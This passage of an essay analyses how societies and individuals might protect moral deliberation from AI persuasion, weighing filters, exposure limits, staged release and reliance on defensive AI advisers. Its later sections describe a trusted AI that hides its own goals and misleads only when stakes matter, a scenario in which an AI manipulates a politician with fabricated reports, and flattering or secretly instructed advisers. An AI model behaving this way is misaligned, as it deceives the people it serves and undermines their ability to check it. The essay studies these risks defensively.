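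A deliberative poll also reflects the limits of the society that holds it. If Charleston had held one on slavery in 1835, a random sample of citizens would have excluded the people the city enslaved, and local experts would have prepared the briefing. Participants might well have become more confident that slavery was right. A benchmark based on their answers would then have counted the abolitionist pamphlets as a harmful influence.

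### Leaving a way through for unusual ideas

Since no available standard reliably separates moral progress from corruption, people who use filters need ways to limit the damage from mistakes. The simplest is to warn instead of block. Suppose the filter in the earlier example attached warnings to suspect messages instead of blocking them, and readers rejected half of the transformative ideas that carried a warning. Readers would then miss three of the ten ideas instead of six. But 450 more manipulative messages would also reach readers, some of whom would ignore the warnings.

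The wording of the warnings matters too. If the filter tells the woman "This sender may be compromised," she has a reason to dismiss whatever the sender says next, which is how an echo chamber begins. She can check a warning about the message itself, such as "This audit covered only farms that volunteered." For questions about values, warnings should therefore address the message wherever possible, and mention the sender only when there is specific evidence against him.

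She could also set aside time to read messages that the filter flags as strange. In the example, only six of the roughly 930 blocked messages contain transformative ideas. If she read one random blocked message a day, she would wait more than four months on average for the first of the six. The adviser could speed this up by grouping messages that make the same argument. If the trade body's 450 blocked messages repeated only 20 arguments, she could read each argument once. The blocked messages would still be some of the riskiest she could read, which is one reason proposals for protecting whole societies include quarantine and staged release.

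Appeals let someone else reconsider the filter's decision. In 1954 the Los Angeles postmaster had an issue of *One*, an early magazine for gay readers, seized as obscene. The publisher sued, as the John J. Wilcox, Jr. Archives' *Cracking Open the Closet Door* recounts. A federal appeals court sided with the postmaster in 1957, according to MTSU's *One, Inc. v. Olesen (9th Cir.)*. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *One, Incorporated, v. Olesen* (1958). The challenge took more than three years, and it succeeded only because the publisher could take the case beyond the judges who agreed with the postmaster.

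People can appeal only if they know that a filter has blocked their message. In 1836 a minority of the House committee on the post office objected that a ban on abolitionist mail would let any single postmaster censor the press in secret, as Gillman and colleagues document. A filter that silently drops posts has the same fault. But if the filter explains every decision, the trade body also learns how to get past it. Refundable deposits on appeals, like those Christiano suggested for senders, might help, because the trade body would have to risk money on hundreds of appeals and the farmer on only one. A new deliberative panel could then hear the most promising appeals, including those about ideas that no earlier panel had considered, but this would be too slow and expensive for more than a few.

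Keeping blocked messages takes far fewer resources and lets later readers overrule the filter. Bentham's manuscripts survived, unlike the mail that the Charleston mob burned. But when archivists cataloged his writings on sexual liberty in the 1930s, someone added a note, quoted by The Conversation, that publishing them would still lead to prosecution. His earlier essay did not appear until 1978, after England had legalized some sex between men in 1967 and too late to help the people it might have saved from hanging.

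A filter that re-examines its own archive could repeat the mistake of the 1930s. If it has learned what is normal only from the messages it let through, it will probably classify the farmer's post as just as strange five years later. The second review should come from a reviewer with a different idea of what is normal, such as a person from another community or an AI trained on different material.

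## Can limits on exposure protect a population engaged in long reflection?

A filter that judges messages one at a time can block a farmer who has honestly changed his mind and still let through a trade body's most careful manipulation. A society that can't make these judgments reliably could limit its exposure instead. It could restrict how much an outside source says, make people wait before acting on what they hear, or let an idea reach a few people before it reaches everyone. These limits wouldn't require anyone to decide whether a particular message is manipulative, but they would restrict honest speakers as much as attackers.

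### Letting AI compete while people think

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Christiano distinguishes deliberation, in which people work out what they want by thinking, learning and talking, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people toward whatever ideology spreads best, and toward delegating decisions to whatever AI is available first.

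Pausing competition until people have finished thinking would mean halting any economic development that might give someone an advantage. Christiano preferred to let competition continue but shield people from it. For example, two countries that disagreed about whether animals have rights would each leave their business and defense to loyal AI systems, which would build up influence without committing it to any purpose. The citizens would debate the question at their own pace and later tell their AIs how to use the influence. If the AIs shielded them well enough, the citizens' conclusions wouldn't depend on which country was ahead.

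If one of the two countries becomes far stronger before they agree how to share the future, it has little reason to offer the terms both would have accepted at the start. Christiano suggested a quick minimal agreement, such as a promise by both sides to avoid finding out who is winning until they have settled the rest. He admitted this was a pretty weird idea.

He imagined this sheltered period lasting ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but doubted that even this was realistic. Supporters of a long reflection want it to last at least centuries. By his rough estimate, each year's delay in settling space would lose only about a billionth of the future's value, so waiting 10,000 years would lose a thousandth of 1 percent. The bigger danger is a rival who doesn't wait. Christiano's best guess was that people would quickly reach agreements to keep slow deliberators from falling far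 behind, though he wasn't confident of this.

### Postponing the question and choosing the evidence

The AIs in this plan can't easily protect people from one another's persuasion. This is a reason to put off most moral deliberation, as Christiano expected humanity to do during the most dangerous years of AI development. An attacker gains less by changing people's values if those people have agreed not to make permanent decisions yet. Christiano suggested relying on carefully chosen material for moral questions that couldn't wait, and for deliberation once it resumed.

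Postponement suits some questions much better than others. Nobody is worse off today if humanity waits to decide what to do with distant galaxies. But if the woman leaves the forum and puts off her decision about meat, she will probably keep eating it, so the delay gives the trade body all it wanted.

Courts limit exposure on a small scale. Jurors must decide based on the evidence admitted at trial, and in a few highly publicized cases the judge sequesters them, housing them away from the news and other people's opinions until they reach a verdict. These limits are tolerable partly because a trial usually ends within weeks and lawyers for both sides can argue about what the jury should hear. A long reflection would last much longer, and on a new moral question nobody knows in advance what all the sides are, so whoever chooses the material may partly determine the answer.

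### Limits on length and conversation

Limits on length are effective against attackers who rely on volume or on choosing from many possible messages. Christiano gives the example of an attacker who sends the most effective of several drafts. With 1,024 drafts, the average push would be about 3.2. A source that can answer only yes or no has two possible messages, so on the same assumptions its average push can't exceed 0.56 per answer, however intelligent it is. But the pushes add up, so a society would also have to limit the number of answers.

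Some proposals for AI companies apply similar rules to the staff who first talk to a very persuasive new model. The staff would communicate with it only by text, take an hour's break after an hour of conversation, and perhaps accept only proofs, code and scientific prose from it.

Experiments suggest that moderate limits only partly reduce AI persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it kept roughly 70 percent of its persuasive effect. People rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned about 12 points less. They also found it more humanlike, which would help the trade body's system pass as an ordinary member of the forum.

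Replacing live conversation with written statements may be a better tradeoff. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, switching from conversation to a 200-word message would remove about 30 percent of the persuasive effect. Everyone can also read the same written statement and criticize it in public, whereas only one person sees what an AI says in a private conversation. Length limits might protect AI advisers as well. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that longer arguments were more persuasive to AI models, especially on questions with objective answers.

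### Waiting before acting

Waiting periods stop attacks that depend on urgency or on effects that fade. Consumer law already uses short ones. Buyers in the United States have three business days to cancel many door-to-door purchases, and buyers in the European Union have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. Sweden has a longer one for constitutional amendments, which its parliament must pass twice, with a general election in between.

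In the policy experiments, a waiting period lasting until the follow-up months later would have removed about 85 percent of the AI's effect. Hackenburg and colleagues checked only once, so their results don't show whether a week would have been enough. The results also don't show that bad arguments fade faster than good ones, so a waiting period could return people to their old opinions without improving their judgment.

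An attacker can also renew the effect of persuasion as it fades, so a month's wait won't help the woman unless she spends that month away from the trade body's system. A society could likewise require two votes ten years apart before any irreversible moral decision, but a campaign that ran for all ten years could win both votes.

### Trying ideas on small groups first

Under staged exposure, a small group of volunteers hears a new argument first, while observers watch for signs of harm, such as members cutting off their families or demanding that everyone adopt the new view permanently. If nothing goes wrong, another group tries it, and the public hears it only after several trials. This should stop an attack that does obvious damage fairly soon. The volunteers would have to limit their contact with outsiders during the trial, since they might otherwise spread the argument before testing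 is finished.

Suppose a harmful argument has a 0.3 probability of showing its harm in any one group, and the groups' results are independent. The probability that its harm doesn't show in one group is 0.7, so the probability that it doesn't show in any of eight groups is 0.7^8, or about 6 percent. Getting this below 1 percent would take 13 groups.

Harmless arguments can also cause alarm, since people who change their minds about something important often quarrel with their families. If a good argument has a 5 percent chance of looking harmful in each group, its chance of being stopped depends heavily on the rule for stopping arguments.

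| An argument is stopped when it looks harmful in | Harmful arguments that get through | Good arguments that are stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of eight groups | 6% | 34% |
| At least two of eight groups | 26% | 6% |

The calculation fails if the harm looks like moral progress to the people it affects. For example, an argument might leave the volunteers calmer, kinder to one another, and wrongly certain that hens can't suffer. They would say they had seen the truth, and observers who relied on their reports would record a success. The probability of detecting the harm would be zero in each group, so using 8,000 groups instead of eight wouldn't help.

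Harm that looks like progress could make staging nearly useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new arguments are harmful, and half of those look like progress and never raise an alarm. If an alarm in one group is enough to stop an argument, about three of the 50 visibly harmful arguments get through, along with all 50 disguised ones and 597 of the 900 good ones. The share of arguments that are harmful falls only from 10 percent before the trials to 8 percent of what the public hears.

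Observers could do better by examining the volunteers' reasons than by relying on how the volunteers feel. But examining the reasons exposes the observers to the argument too. They could reduce this risk by reading a short written version and having no live contact with the volunteers. Staging also works better for fixed texts than for AI systems that hold conversations, because an AI attacker could behave well in front of the volunteers and start manipulating people after its release.

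### Separate communities that compare conclusions

A society could also divide into communities that think about the same question separately and later compare their answers. An attacker would then have to succeed several times. If it has an independent 10 percent chance of corrupting each of five communities, it has a 41 percent chance of corrupting at least one but less than a 1 percent chance of corrupting three or more. Following the majority would be much safer than relying on a single community.

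But the majority may be wrong even if no one has manipulated it, and the one dissenting community may have made a moral discovery. Comparing conclusions shows people where to look more closely. It could also reveal accidents of history, since the order in which people encounter arguments can affect what they conclude. If communities that read the same material in different orders end up agreeing, the order probably wasn't decisive.

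Research on scientific communities gives mixed support for separation. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated scientists learning from their own and their colleagues' experiments. In some settings, the community was more reliable when its members knew less about one another's results, though it took longer to reach a conclusion. When results are widely shared, a run of misleading ones can make everyone give up on the better theory too soon.

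*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) found that this benefit often disappeared under different model settings, and concluded that reducing contact is poor general advice. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) points out that arrangements that preserve a range of theories can also delay agreement on a successful one.

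These models leave out the attackers that make separation attractive. Willis (2026), in *A social defense of strategic epistemic isolation*, argues that voluntary isolation by some groups can help the wider community when misinformation is rampant or pressure to conform is strong. This argument fits a long reflection under attack better than Zollman's original case does. But simulated scientists eventually get experimental results that favor the better theory, whereas a community that reached the wrong conclusion about hens might never get a result that corrected it.

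### Keeping a record to return to

A record of earlier views helps counter slow manipulation, in which each push is too small to raise suspicion. If the woman had written down her views and reasons at the start, she could compare them with what she believes now and see the whole change. She might then ask which arguments changed her mind and whether they still seem good.

In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post by Dai, one reader suggested committing in advance to humanity's 2026 values as a limit on later change. The reader reasoned that if almost everyone came to hold values that people in 2026 would hate, some all-consuming ideology had probably taken over. But the reader acknowledged that earlier civilizations following this rule would probably have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands.

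The record is more useful as a reason to reopen a question than as a veto on change. If current views differed enough from the recorded ones, that could trigger a review by people who hadn't heard the arguments that caused the change. The people whose views had changed couldn't do this well by themselves, because they would judge the old views by their new values. The reviewers would be biased toward the old views, so they would need to hear the reasons for the change before deciding anything.

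People also have to be able to reopen questions they have settled. A society can reopen a debate about hens unless it has instructed AI systems to enforce one answer forever. Christiano's preferred intervention was to restrict some kinds of binding commitments that AI might make possible. One of his largest worries about the period after AI alignment was that people could lock in a mistaken view. Restricting commitments is also easier to justify than restricting speech, since people could still hear and say whatever they liked.

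### Would shelter damage moral development?

Dai had already warned that isolation would harm moral development. In a comment on *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, he asked whether human reasoning had advanced as far as it had only because of competition. In his account, the intellectual standards of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest and through societies adopting them to avoid being conquered or to live as well as their rivals. Without such pressure, he suggested, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, because people choose beliefs partly to signal things about themselves.

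Christiano shared some of this fear. A community with terrible habits of reasoning would normally lose influence to people with more accurate views, but under his plan its AIs would protect its share of the future. Still, he saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck, and he thought many cases of decline depended on violence or insecure property. Dai acknowledged having no direct evidence of permanent decline but thought standards of public argument were already getting much worse.

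Evidence from isolated communities doesn't settle whether limiting exposure would protect a population. Herdt (2026), in *Flourishing and the Temptations of Epistemic Isolation*, argues that enmity and isolation weaken a community's capacity to seek truth, using contemporary evangelical Christianity in the United States as an example. In that example, isolation comes with hostility to outsiders, which a sheltered population might avoid. Christiano suggested keeping some safe forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live. That would test whether a community's ideas make its members' lives go well, but it would reveal little about how the community treats animals such as hens.

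Shelter might also change what people care about. The woman's doubts matter to her partly because farms are raising hens right now and she could do something about it. If she considered the same question in a society that had already solved its urgent problems, it might feel more like a hobby, and so she might form different values.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues more broadly that extra time to think won't be enough, because humans are bad at philosophy, overconfident about it, and easy to manipulate. Dai's main hope is that people have somehow made moral progress over a very long time, and that they can continue if they preserve the conditions that made it possible. Ord replied that he saw this as part of the long reflection, not an alternative to it. He was wary of formalizing the process because this could make people more likely to get stuck in traps. His warning applies to every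 protocol here. Nobody knows exactly which habits produced moral progress, so a limit on exposure might remove one of them.

### Who would set and enforce the limits?

Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that many small local choices add up within decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks it could fairly be called "world government". People might also come to see a static world of discussion as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

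In a discussion of the post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter argued that a long reflection could allow changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as reversing them wasn't impossible. Another reply was that almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible with unlimited effort, so someone still has to decide how much effort is too much. Christiano's plan avoids part of the problem because it lets the economy and technology keep changing. But it still requires control over what reaches people, and messages are much harder to keep out than factories.

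Voluntary limits would need less force. Christiano expected that people could usually avoid attackers' messages if they wanted to, much as most people today can avoid being shot. The woman could join a sheltered community without requiring her neighbors to do the same. But many people might prefer to keep arguing online, and a friend who did so could pass the trade body's arguments on to her. Christiano also expected the most easily manipulated people to lose their influence over the future for a time, though he thought many would regain it later. Voluntary protection could therefore leave the most careful people making decisions for everyone else.

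Any limits would have political opponents. As Christiano noted, limits would hurt people who can afford a lot of advertising or whose views do well in shouting matches, and those people might rush to use their advantages before the limits took effect. The authority that sets the limits would also gain power, and an attacker might try to take control of that authority.

Some protocols give that authority much less discretion than others. A 200-word limit applies equally to the trade body and the animal-rights group, even though it favors whichever side has the simpler case. Choosing which arguments go to trial groups, or which books a sheltered community may read, gives officials far more control over the result. It would help if every limit expired on a fixed date unless a large majority renewed it. A small group could then end the restrictions but couldn't prolong them, which reverses the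 veto that worried Hanson.

### Could separated communities trust each other again?

Communities that have lived apart for a long time may find it hard to resume honest discussion. Christiano worried that one might have become adversarial during the separation, and the other would have no easy way to tell. Small groups whose members trusted one another could still make progress, but outsiders might not believe what they had learned.

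He suggested that communities could share details of their histories, or that people could join new communities whose origins everyone trusted. He called these approaches exotic. Sharing histories also makes manipulation possible, since each community can choose which details to include.

A safer start would be to exchange very little. Before separating, the communities could choose 100 moral questions, and when they met again they could send each other only yes-or-no answers, which leave no room for an emotional story or a misleading statistic. If their answers matched on 90 questions, they could concentrate on the other ten, sending written reasons to a few volunteers on each side before any wider discussion. But matching answers might mean that the same attacker had reached both communities. And to resolve the remaining disagreements, some people would have to listen at length to others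 whose values had changed for reasons the listeners couldn't fully check.

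## What new risks come from trusting a defensive AI?

Most of the protections described so far require the woman to trust her adviser. She reads its notes, lets it sort her messages, and might act on its estimate of her considered view. A disloyal or mistaken adviser could therefore do more harm than the trade body's system, which has spent three months trying to earn the trust she already gives her adviser.

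### Why a good adviser is hard to doubt

A defensive AI may have a long record of being right and information about what worries its user. It may also control much of what the user sees, so if it misled them, it could hide the posts that would correct the mistake.

The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a politician whose AI earns his trust and then manipulates him. The AI warns him about an infrastructure bill, he ignores the warning, and his state ends up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI spends hours helping him recover, and he learns to listen when it objects. Later, it tries to convince him that his longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. Over a month, his chief of staff mentions that the adviser has often been absent, a think tank report includes graphs that make the adviser's past suggestions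 look bad, and constituents write in to demand the opposite of what the adviser recommended. AI produced the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI shows him the weakest counterarguments it can find.

The AI doesn't need a brilliant argument to succeed, because the politician remembers that it was right last time and he was wrong. But a patient attacker would also have told him the truth about the bill, so that episode is weak evidence of the AI's honesty. He also gets less feedback this time. He learned from the repair bill that he had been wrong about infrastructure, but if he fires a loyal adviser, he may never find out that it was a mistake.

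The essay assumes that AI systems outperform people at every remote job and that there are no safeguards. One commenter objected that human technical advisers are often biased too. The commenter said that they exaggerate the threats they study and that politicians trust them too much or too little, but that democracies have coped. The author replied that human advisers have found it hard to influence many decision makers at once, and that officials still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI might also summarize the documents and conversations that an official would use to check its advice. The commenter agreed that the temptation to defer to such systems would be strong, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

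The comparison with human advisers is more reassuring for governments than for individuals. A minister has rival advisers, a political opposition and journalists who look for mistakes, but nobody checks how the woman reached her opinion about hens.

Using an AI every day may do more to build trust in it than personalization does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI could draw on earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a long survey, and a third's had no information about the user. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the AI, rated it as more competent, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalization made little difference to these changes. People whose AI could draw on earlier conversations, and those whose AI had no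 information about them, also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Because everyone used an AI, the experiment can't show how people's attitudes would have changed without one.

### Four ways a trusted adviser can fail

**The AI pursues its own aims.** Training rewards behavior that looks good to the grader, and a system can learn to behave well in training while acquiring a goal its developers didn't intend. If revealing that goal would get the system replaced, it has a reason to be helpful almost all the time and to mislead people only when a decision matters to the goal. It may be able to do this without lying, by emphasizing some evidence and leaving out the rest. If the adviser's goal were to keep the woman using it, for example, it could repeatedly mention small mistakes by the friends she might otherwise consult.

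**The AI's maker or a government directs it.** In the most direct form of capture, the maker can retrain a defensive AI or add hidden instructions so that it serves someone other than its user. Suppose the company behind the woman's adviser takes money from the trade body and tells the adviser to treat doubts about meat as a symptom of stress. The adviser could still give her excellent help with everything else. A government could order the same change, and a foreign state might tamper with the training data to give the system a secret loyalty.

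The fund experiment shows that a chatbot working for a bank can do real harm. Covert arguments had little effect in the eight-week field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, but the chatbot could make them only when its topic came up. The woman regularly asks her adviser about meat, which gives it more chances to persuade her.

A model may also refuse some instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's tests before their experiment, GPT-5.6-terra refused in 5 of 10 runs to argue for a flat tax even if it raised taxes on people with lower incomes. Refusals like this could hinder a business that rents a model, but the company that trains the model can train it to comply.

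**It flatters its user.** Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like being told they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more than humans did. The models also said, on average, that the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

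Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. On a seven-point scale, people with the flattering AI rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. The models tested are now old, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says flattery has declined across model generations but hasn't disappeared.

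A flattering adviser supports whatever the user already feels, so it doesn't push everyone toward the same conclusion. If the woman wants to defend meat on Monday, it will call her reasons sensible, and if she feels guilty on Thursday, it will praise her compassion. She may become more confident each time without learning anything. It would also be bad at protecting her from the trade body, because she likes her friend in the forum and wouldn't enjoy a warning about him.

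**It sincerely passes on mistaken philosophy.** Suppose training has given the adviser the theory that only beings who can plan for the future matter morally, and that theory is false. The adviser explains it clearly, answers the woman's objections, and convinces her that hens don't matter. The adviser has been loyal and honest, and nobody has attacked her, but she still ends up with the wrong view.

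*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, argues that very persuasive AI could undermine people's reasons for believing things even when the AI's conclusions are true. It assumes that AI will become far more persuasive than people and may not become reliably truthful. The first assumption already looks fairly secure, given how the champion debaters did.

The paper's main argument relies on what philosophers call undercutting defeat, in which new information removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red, you lose your reason for thinking the wall is red, although it may still be red. Learning that an argument came from a highly persuasive but unreliable AI has a similar effect, because such an AI can argue convincingly for false conclusions. As these arguments become common,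 people lose some of their justification for beliefs they form through any argument. The paper also warns that such AI could encourage motivated reasoning, since people could ask it for a persuasive case for whatever they already wanted to believe.

This is less of a problem when people can check the conclusion independently, but the woman can't check her adviser's moral theories that way. People may not examine moral advice very closely either. In experiments on everyday moral dilemmas, Landes (2026) found that people deferred to advice from an AI. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though bad reasons could make it less persuasive. People might therefore readily accept a mistaken theory that sounded respectable.

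### Losing the ability to check

All of these failures are harder to notice if people stop thinking for themselves, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they set puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and offered a chatbot that was sometimes confidently wrong. When its advice was wrong, people's accuracy fell to about 31 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, which is worrying for a defense that works by earning trust.

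Relying on AI can also make people worse at a task once the AI is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the largest, people worked on fraction problems, about half with an AI that would give them the answers. The researchers then removed the AI and set three more problems. The group that had the AI solved 71 percent of these, and the other group solved 77 percent. In an earlier experiment the gap was bigger, 57 percent to 74 percent, but the way the researchers excluded participants may have exaggerated it.

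The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for answers.

| How people said they used the AI | Problems solved afterward, without it |
|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 76% |
| Not at all | 89% |
| No AI available (control group) | 77% |

People chose how to use the AI, so their choice may not explain all of these differences, although the groups had scored about the same on an initial test.

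A fifteen-minute fractions task can't show how years of moral advice would affect people, but other research points in a similar direction. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)* found that people solving logic puzzles asked an AI for help more often when help was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once they had to work alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On (2026)* followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Its results suggest that skills grow more slowly when AI replaces practice, but not when AI supplements it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled experiments can measure learning but are small, and the larger datasets on everyday AI use don't measure it.

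Some skills are also safe to lose. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars. The woman could likewise let her adviser do the statistics on chicken welfare. But she can't judge her adviser's moral advice unless she can tell when a conclusion doesn't follow and work out what matters to her.

### Deference in real conversations

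Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people were giving up too much of their judgment to AI. They used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading individual users' chats. They looked for three risks: that the AI would distort someone's picture of reality, that it would replace their value judgments with its own, and that it would lead them to act against their values.

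The second risk is the most relevant to deliberation. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 2,100 conversations had a severe potential for distorted value judgments, meaning that the user systematically handed moral judgments to the AI. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of these. All three risks were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind.

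Users usually accepted the AI's views willingly. They asked whether they were in the wrong or whether their partner was manipulative, and they seldom disagreed with the answer. They also gave these risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's value judgments or on messages it had written for them, but users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favorably.

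In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of someone making a value judgment that went against their own values. But their method could detect this only if the user recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had gradually changed over a year would probably see nothing to complain about.

### "Protect my values from change"

Even an adviser that does exactly what its user asks can prevent her from correcting a mistake. Suppose that five years ago, before the woman had any doubts about meat, she told her adviser to protect her values from change. The request would be understandable in a world full of systems like the trade body's. The adviser predicts that a documentary about hatcheries would make her uneasy, so it never recommends the film. When a friend writes to her about giving up meat, the adviser leaves that part out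 of its summary. She never begins to doubt eating meat, which is what the trade body wants, and it didn't have to message her.

Some requests like this are reasonable. A man who has stopped drinking may ask his friends to keep him out of bars because he knows he'll want a drink there. Someone who has watched a relative join a cult may want protection even from arguments they would find convincing. These people have seen what they want to avoid and know which weakness they're guarding against, whereas the woman would be protecting a view she had never examined.

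The effect could be large over a lifetime. Suppose ordinary life gives her a 5 percent chance each year of reconsidering a mistaken value. Over 40 years, she has about an 87 percent chance of reconsidering it at least once. If the adviser's filtering reduces the yearly chance to 0.5 percent, the 40-year chance falls to about 18 percent.

Measuring whether her choices match her current values wouldn't reveal the problem, because the filter keeps those values from changing. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, which the filter would stop her from doing.

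Making the request expire after a few years would help only a little, because she would decide whether to renew it using the values the adviser had preserved and the information it had let through. A narrower request would be better. She could ask for protection from lies, threats and constant pressure, and ask to keep hearing serious arguments even if they might change her mind.

Her adviser could also ask at the start whether she would want to know if her values were mistaken. If she says yes, the adviser shouldn't hide the documentary. If she says no, overriding her is much harder to justify, at least while the request affects only her. She has a weaker claim to make the same choice for her children, who might grow up without ever hearing a serious argument against their parents' views.

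### What safeguards would help?

No single safeguard deals with all four failures. Nobody has tested most of these safeguards for this purpose, so the ratings below are judgments about how well each would probably work.

| Safeguard | AI's own aims | Direction by maker or government | Flattery | Mistaken philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Some help, unless the AI can recognize a test | Good at finding consistent bias | Good | Little help |
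| A model the user controls | Little help | Good after release | Little help | Little help |
| Easy switching | Some help | Some help | Could make it worse | Little help |
| A second adviser | Some help, if the two don't cooperate | Good, if the makers are independent | Little help if both flatter | Some help, if their mistakes differ |
| A legal duty of loyalty | Indirect help | Good against makers, weaker against governments | Some help | Little help |
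| Regular practice without AI | Helps the user notice | Helps the user notice | Helps the user notice | Helps the user notice |

Outside audits can find biases that are too small for one user to see. Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 questions that a fair adviser would answer in a trade body's favor half the time. If hidden instructions raise this to 55 percent, the difference is about three times the typical chance variation. A user who asked only ten questions could not tell the bias from chance. Auditors could also test for flattery by describing the same quarrel from each person's side and checking whether the adviser tells both of them they were right. But they have no list of correct answers against which to check the adviser's moral advice.

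Auditors also need access that the company can't restrict too much. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI systems. Each analysis used about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the plans, and the company paid for the work. Protecting users' privacy justifies some of this control, but an auditor looking for evidence that a company had misused its own adviser would need more independence.

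If the woman ran a model on her own computer, its maker couldn't secretly change its instructions, and a government would find it harder to force a change. But the model would still have any bias its maker had trained into it, and she could more easily set it to flatter her or shut out arguments she disliked.

If switching were easy, she could take her records to another company when she lost confidence in her adviser, though this wouldn't help if she never discovered the problem. Easy switching gives companies a reason to avoid scandals, but it may also reward flattery, since people in the experiments preferred the AI that flattered them.

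A second adviser is more useful if it can read the original messages, because the first adviser's summaries may leave out the important part. If the first adviser has wrongly hidden 20 messages, a second adviser that checks a random tenth of everything hidden has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If the first has wrongly hidden only one crucial message, the chance is 10 percent. The second adviser should also come from a different maker and, ideally, have different training, so that the two are less likely to share a mistake.

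A duty of loyalty would legally require an adviser's maker to put the user's interests first, as a trustee must. The duty could include disclosing conflicts of interest and showing users the adviser's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that showing the instructions would help, since people who saw them changed their views only about half as much. But a government that wanted to influence people could exempt itself, and a sincere philosophical mistake wouldn't breach the duty.

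Practicing without AI is the most direct way to counter skill loss, and the woman can start without anyone's permission. She could write down what she thinks about a question before consulting her adviser, then ask it for hints or objections before asking for its opinion. Once a month, she could work through an unfamiliar moral argument alone or discuss one with a friend. This would take time, and some of her unaided conclusions would be worse than her adviser's. But if she couldn't explain her view of hens without consulting it, she would know she had relied on it too much.

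## What happens when a whole population relies on the same defensive AI?

A mistaken adviser can mislead a person, but friends may notice the error and point it out. They are much less likely to notice if they rely on the same adviser. Sharing a defense can therefore leave each person as well protected as before while exposing the group to correlated failure, in which many people go wrong at once because their defenses have the same flaw.

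Suppose 1,001 people are deciding what humans owe to hens. Each has a defensive AI that misses 10 percent of manipulative messages, and anyone whose AI misses a message falls for it. A trade body sends everyone the same manipulative message. If the AIs fail independently, the message will mislead about 100 people, and almost certainly fewer than 150. If everyone uses the same AI, the message has a 90 percent chance of misleading nobody and a 10 percent chance of misleading everybody. Either way, each person's risk is 10 percent and the average number misled is about 100. But if the group votes on the question, the trade body has practically no chance of misleading a majority when the AIs fail independently, and a 10 percent chance when everyone uses the same AI.

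The trade body can improve those odds by testing 20 messages on its own copy of the shared AI and posting only one that gets through. If each message has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.

People with independent AIs would still be vulnerable to a persistent attacker. If the trade body sent all 20 messages to everyone, each person would again have an 88 percent chance of falling for at least one. But about 900 AIs would flag each message, so people would soon warn one another about the campaign. If everyone shared one AI, a rehearsed message that got past it would be flagged to no one.

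Real defenses would probably fall between these extremes. The middle column below assumes that 5 percent of messages get past every AI and that the AIs otherwise fail independently, with each still missing 10 percent overall.

| Chance of misleading everyone | Independent AIs | Half of misses shared | One shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one untested message | Practically zero | 5% | 10% |
| After rehearsing 20 messages | Practically zero | 64% | 88% |

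Halving the overlap halves the danger from a single untested message, but it helps much less against an attacker who can test messages on several of the AIs first.

### Algorithmic monoculture

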